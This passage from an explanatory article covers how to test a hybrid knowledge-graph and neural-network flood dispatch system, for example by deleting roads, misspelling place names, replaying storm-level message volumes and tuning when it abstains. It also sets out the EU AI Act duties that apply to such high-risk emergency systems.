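Testing on the held-out disaster can also show how much labelling time the graph saves. The tester gives each system no labels from the new disaster, then 50, then 200. If the hybrid reaches the required accuracy with no labels and the network alone needs 200, the graph has saved one clerk an hour and forty minutes, at 30 seconds a label. Saving that time at the start of a flood may be worth more than saving thousands of labels in a quiet year.

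Floods destroy roads, so the tester should also delete roads from a copy of the graph and see how the warnings change. Suppose the county has opened a second road to St Anne, Ferry Lane. The graph then correctly contains no triple that makes Route 9 the "only access". The tester deletes Ferry Lane and sends the message about Mill Bridge. The hospital is now cut off, but the control room's rule gives no warning because it requires an "only access to" triple.

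The solution is to store the roads themselves and compute access when it's needed. The program removes the flooded bridge and all closed roads from a copy of the map, then searches outwards from the ambulance station along the remaining roads. If the search doesn't reach St Anne, the hospital is cut off. Nobody has to foresee which combination of closures will matter.

Testers can measure how gaps in the records affect the system by deleting links at random while the simulated roads stay open. If the graph stores "only access to" triples, a missing triple leads to a missed warning. If the program searches the roads instead, it treats a missing road as closed and raises a false alarm. A tester who deletes 5% and then 20% of the links should count the two errors separately, because a false alarm about a hospital may take one phone call to resolve, but a missed warning can leave patients without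 an ambulance.

People under stress misspell names, and speech recognition garbles them. To test the system, someone can write five variants of each of 40 local place names, such as "Mil Bridge", "Millbridge", "the mill crossing", a local nickname and whatever the telephone transcription produces. That gives 200 messages with known answers. The tester then counts how many the system links to the right node, to a wrong node and to none. A wrong link is the most dangerous outcome, because the dispatcher sees a complete chain that leads to a different hospital.

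Testers should measure delay at the message volume of a storm. Suppose the system takes two seconds per message, so it can handle 30 a minute. On a normal day 20 arrive each minute and no queue forms. If a storm brings 60 a minute, the queue grows by 30 messages every minute. After an hour 1,800 are waiting, and a new message takes an hour to reach the screen. A monthly average would hide this delay. The tester should replay the busiest hour on record at twice the speed and record the delay for the slowest 5% of messages.

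After Helene, parts of the Asheville area had no mobile service or internet for weeks, according to Esri. A hybrid that sends each message to a language model in a distant data centre stops working when the connection fails. The graph and the rules need little computing power and can run on a machine in the control room, so the county should also test the system with the network cable unplugged to see which functions still work.

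Finally, the system must be able to abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose, for illustration, that it answers all 1,000 test messages and gets 100 wrong. If it instead passes the 200 messages with the lowest confidence to a person, it might get only 24 of the other 800 wrong, lowering its error rate on the messages it answers from 10% to 3%. A clerk would need an hour and forty minutes to handle those 200. The county can choose the confidence threshold by comparing that work with the errors it avoids. It should make this comparison on disasters held out of training, because the confidence scores may be less reliable in an unfamiliar flood.

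A hybrid can also abstain on grounds that are unavailable to a network alone. A place name may not match any node in the graph, two reports may contradict each other, or nobody may have checked a road for a year. The screen should show the reason, for example "flood at Mill Bridge likely, access to St Anne unconfirmed", so that the dispatcher knows which phone call to make.

### A warning from an out-of-date graph

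Suppose Ferry Lane opened in the spring and the county added it to the road register, but the weekly import from the register to the graph had stopped working in March and nobody noticed. The graph would still contain (Route 9, only access to, St Anne Hospital).

At 2:10 one night, the message "water rising at Mill Bridge" arrives. The network again gives probabilities of 0.8 for the flood and 0.9 for the place. Their product, 0.72, is just above the county's threshold of 0.7, so the warning appears. The trace is complete and faithful. The dispatcher moves an ambulance across the river before the bridge closes, which leaves one fewer for the town.

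At 2:50 a driver reports by radio that Ferry Lane is open. The dispatcher deletes the outdated triple, and the warning disappears. At 3:40 Ferry Lane floods too. St Anne is now cut off, but no warning appears because the graph has no "only access to" triple. The correction was right at the time, but it disabled the warning less than an hour before the hospital needed it.

The missing warning is worse than the false one, because a driver or dispatcher can dispute a false warning by checking its chain of reasoning. Storing roads and closures would have prevented the missing warning, because once Ferry Lane was reported under water, the search would have found no route to the hospital. For the same reason, dispatchers should record new roads and closures and let the program work out conclusions such as "only access".

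A date on each triple would have helped with the first failure. If entries unchecked for a year are right 90% of the time, the probability of the warning falls to 0.72 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65, below the threshold. The screen could then prompt the dispatcher to confirm access to St Anne instead of stating that the hospital may be cut off. The same discount would apply if the old triple were still true, so the prompt has to be as visible as a warning. Comparing the number of roads in the register and in the graph each day would have been even easier, and would have caught the broken import in March.

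For a later inquiry, the county should save the message, the network's two probabilities, the triples and rule behind the warning, and the name of the person who deleted a triple. With a dated copy of the graph, reviewers can rerun the rule and get 0.72 again. To reproduce the 0.8 and 0.9, they also need the version of the network that was running that night.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, some of this record-keeping will become a legal duty. Annex III of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls from the public, dispatch or prioritize police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage emergency patients. The Mill Bridge system falls under this entry if it ranks calls or crews. A tool that only maps which hospitals a flood could isolate, or that sorts social media posts, may fall outside it, unless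 staff use the output to decide who gets help first.

The act makes an exception for systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. A builder would have trouble claiming that exception for a program that determines which calls a person hears first.

Providers must design high-risk systems to log events automatically and produce output that users can interpret. Providers must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and under what conditions it may fail, which the tests with held-out disasters and deleted roads would show. People must be able to override or stop the system, and the act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use the system must put trained people in charge of it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform people when it helps to make decisions about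 them. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. They can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A caller who waited two hours for an ambulance could use this right. The act doesn't require a knowledge graph, any other particular design or an account of a network's weights, but a rule trace with a dated copy of the graph would make the explanation much easier to write. A path that a program added after the network had decided would be a poor basis for the explanation.

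The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation was not postponed, but it depends on a classification that was, so it will probably have little effect before the later date. Systems already in service by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Correcting a triple would hardly count as such a change, but a new rule for ranking calls might. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include most control rooms, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

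Builders can't yet rely on official standards for most of these duties. If a provider follows the EU's harmonised standards, its system is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.
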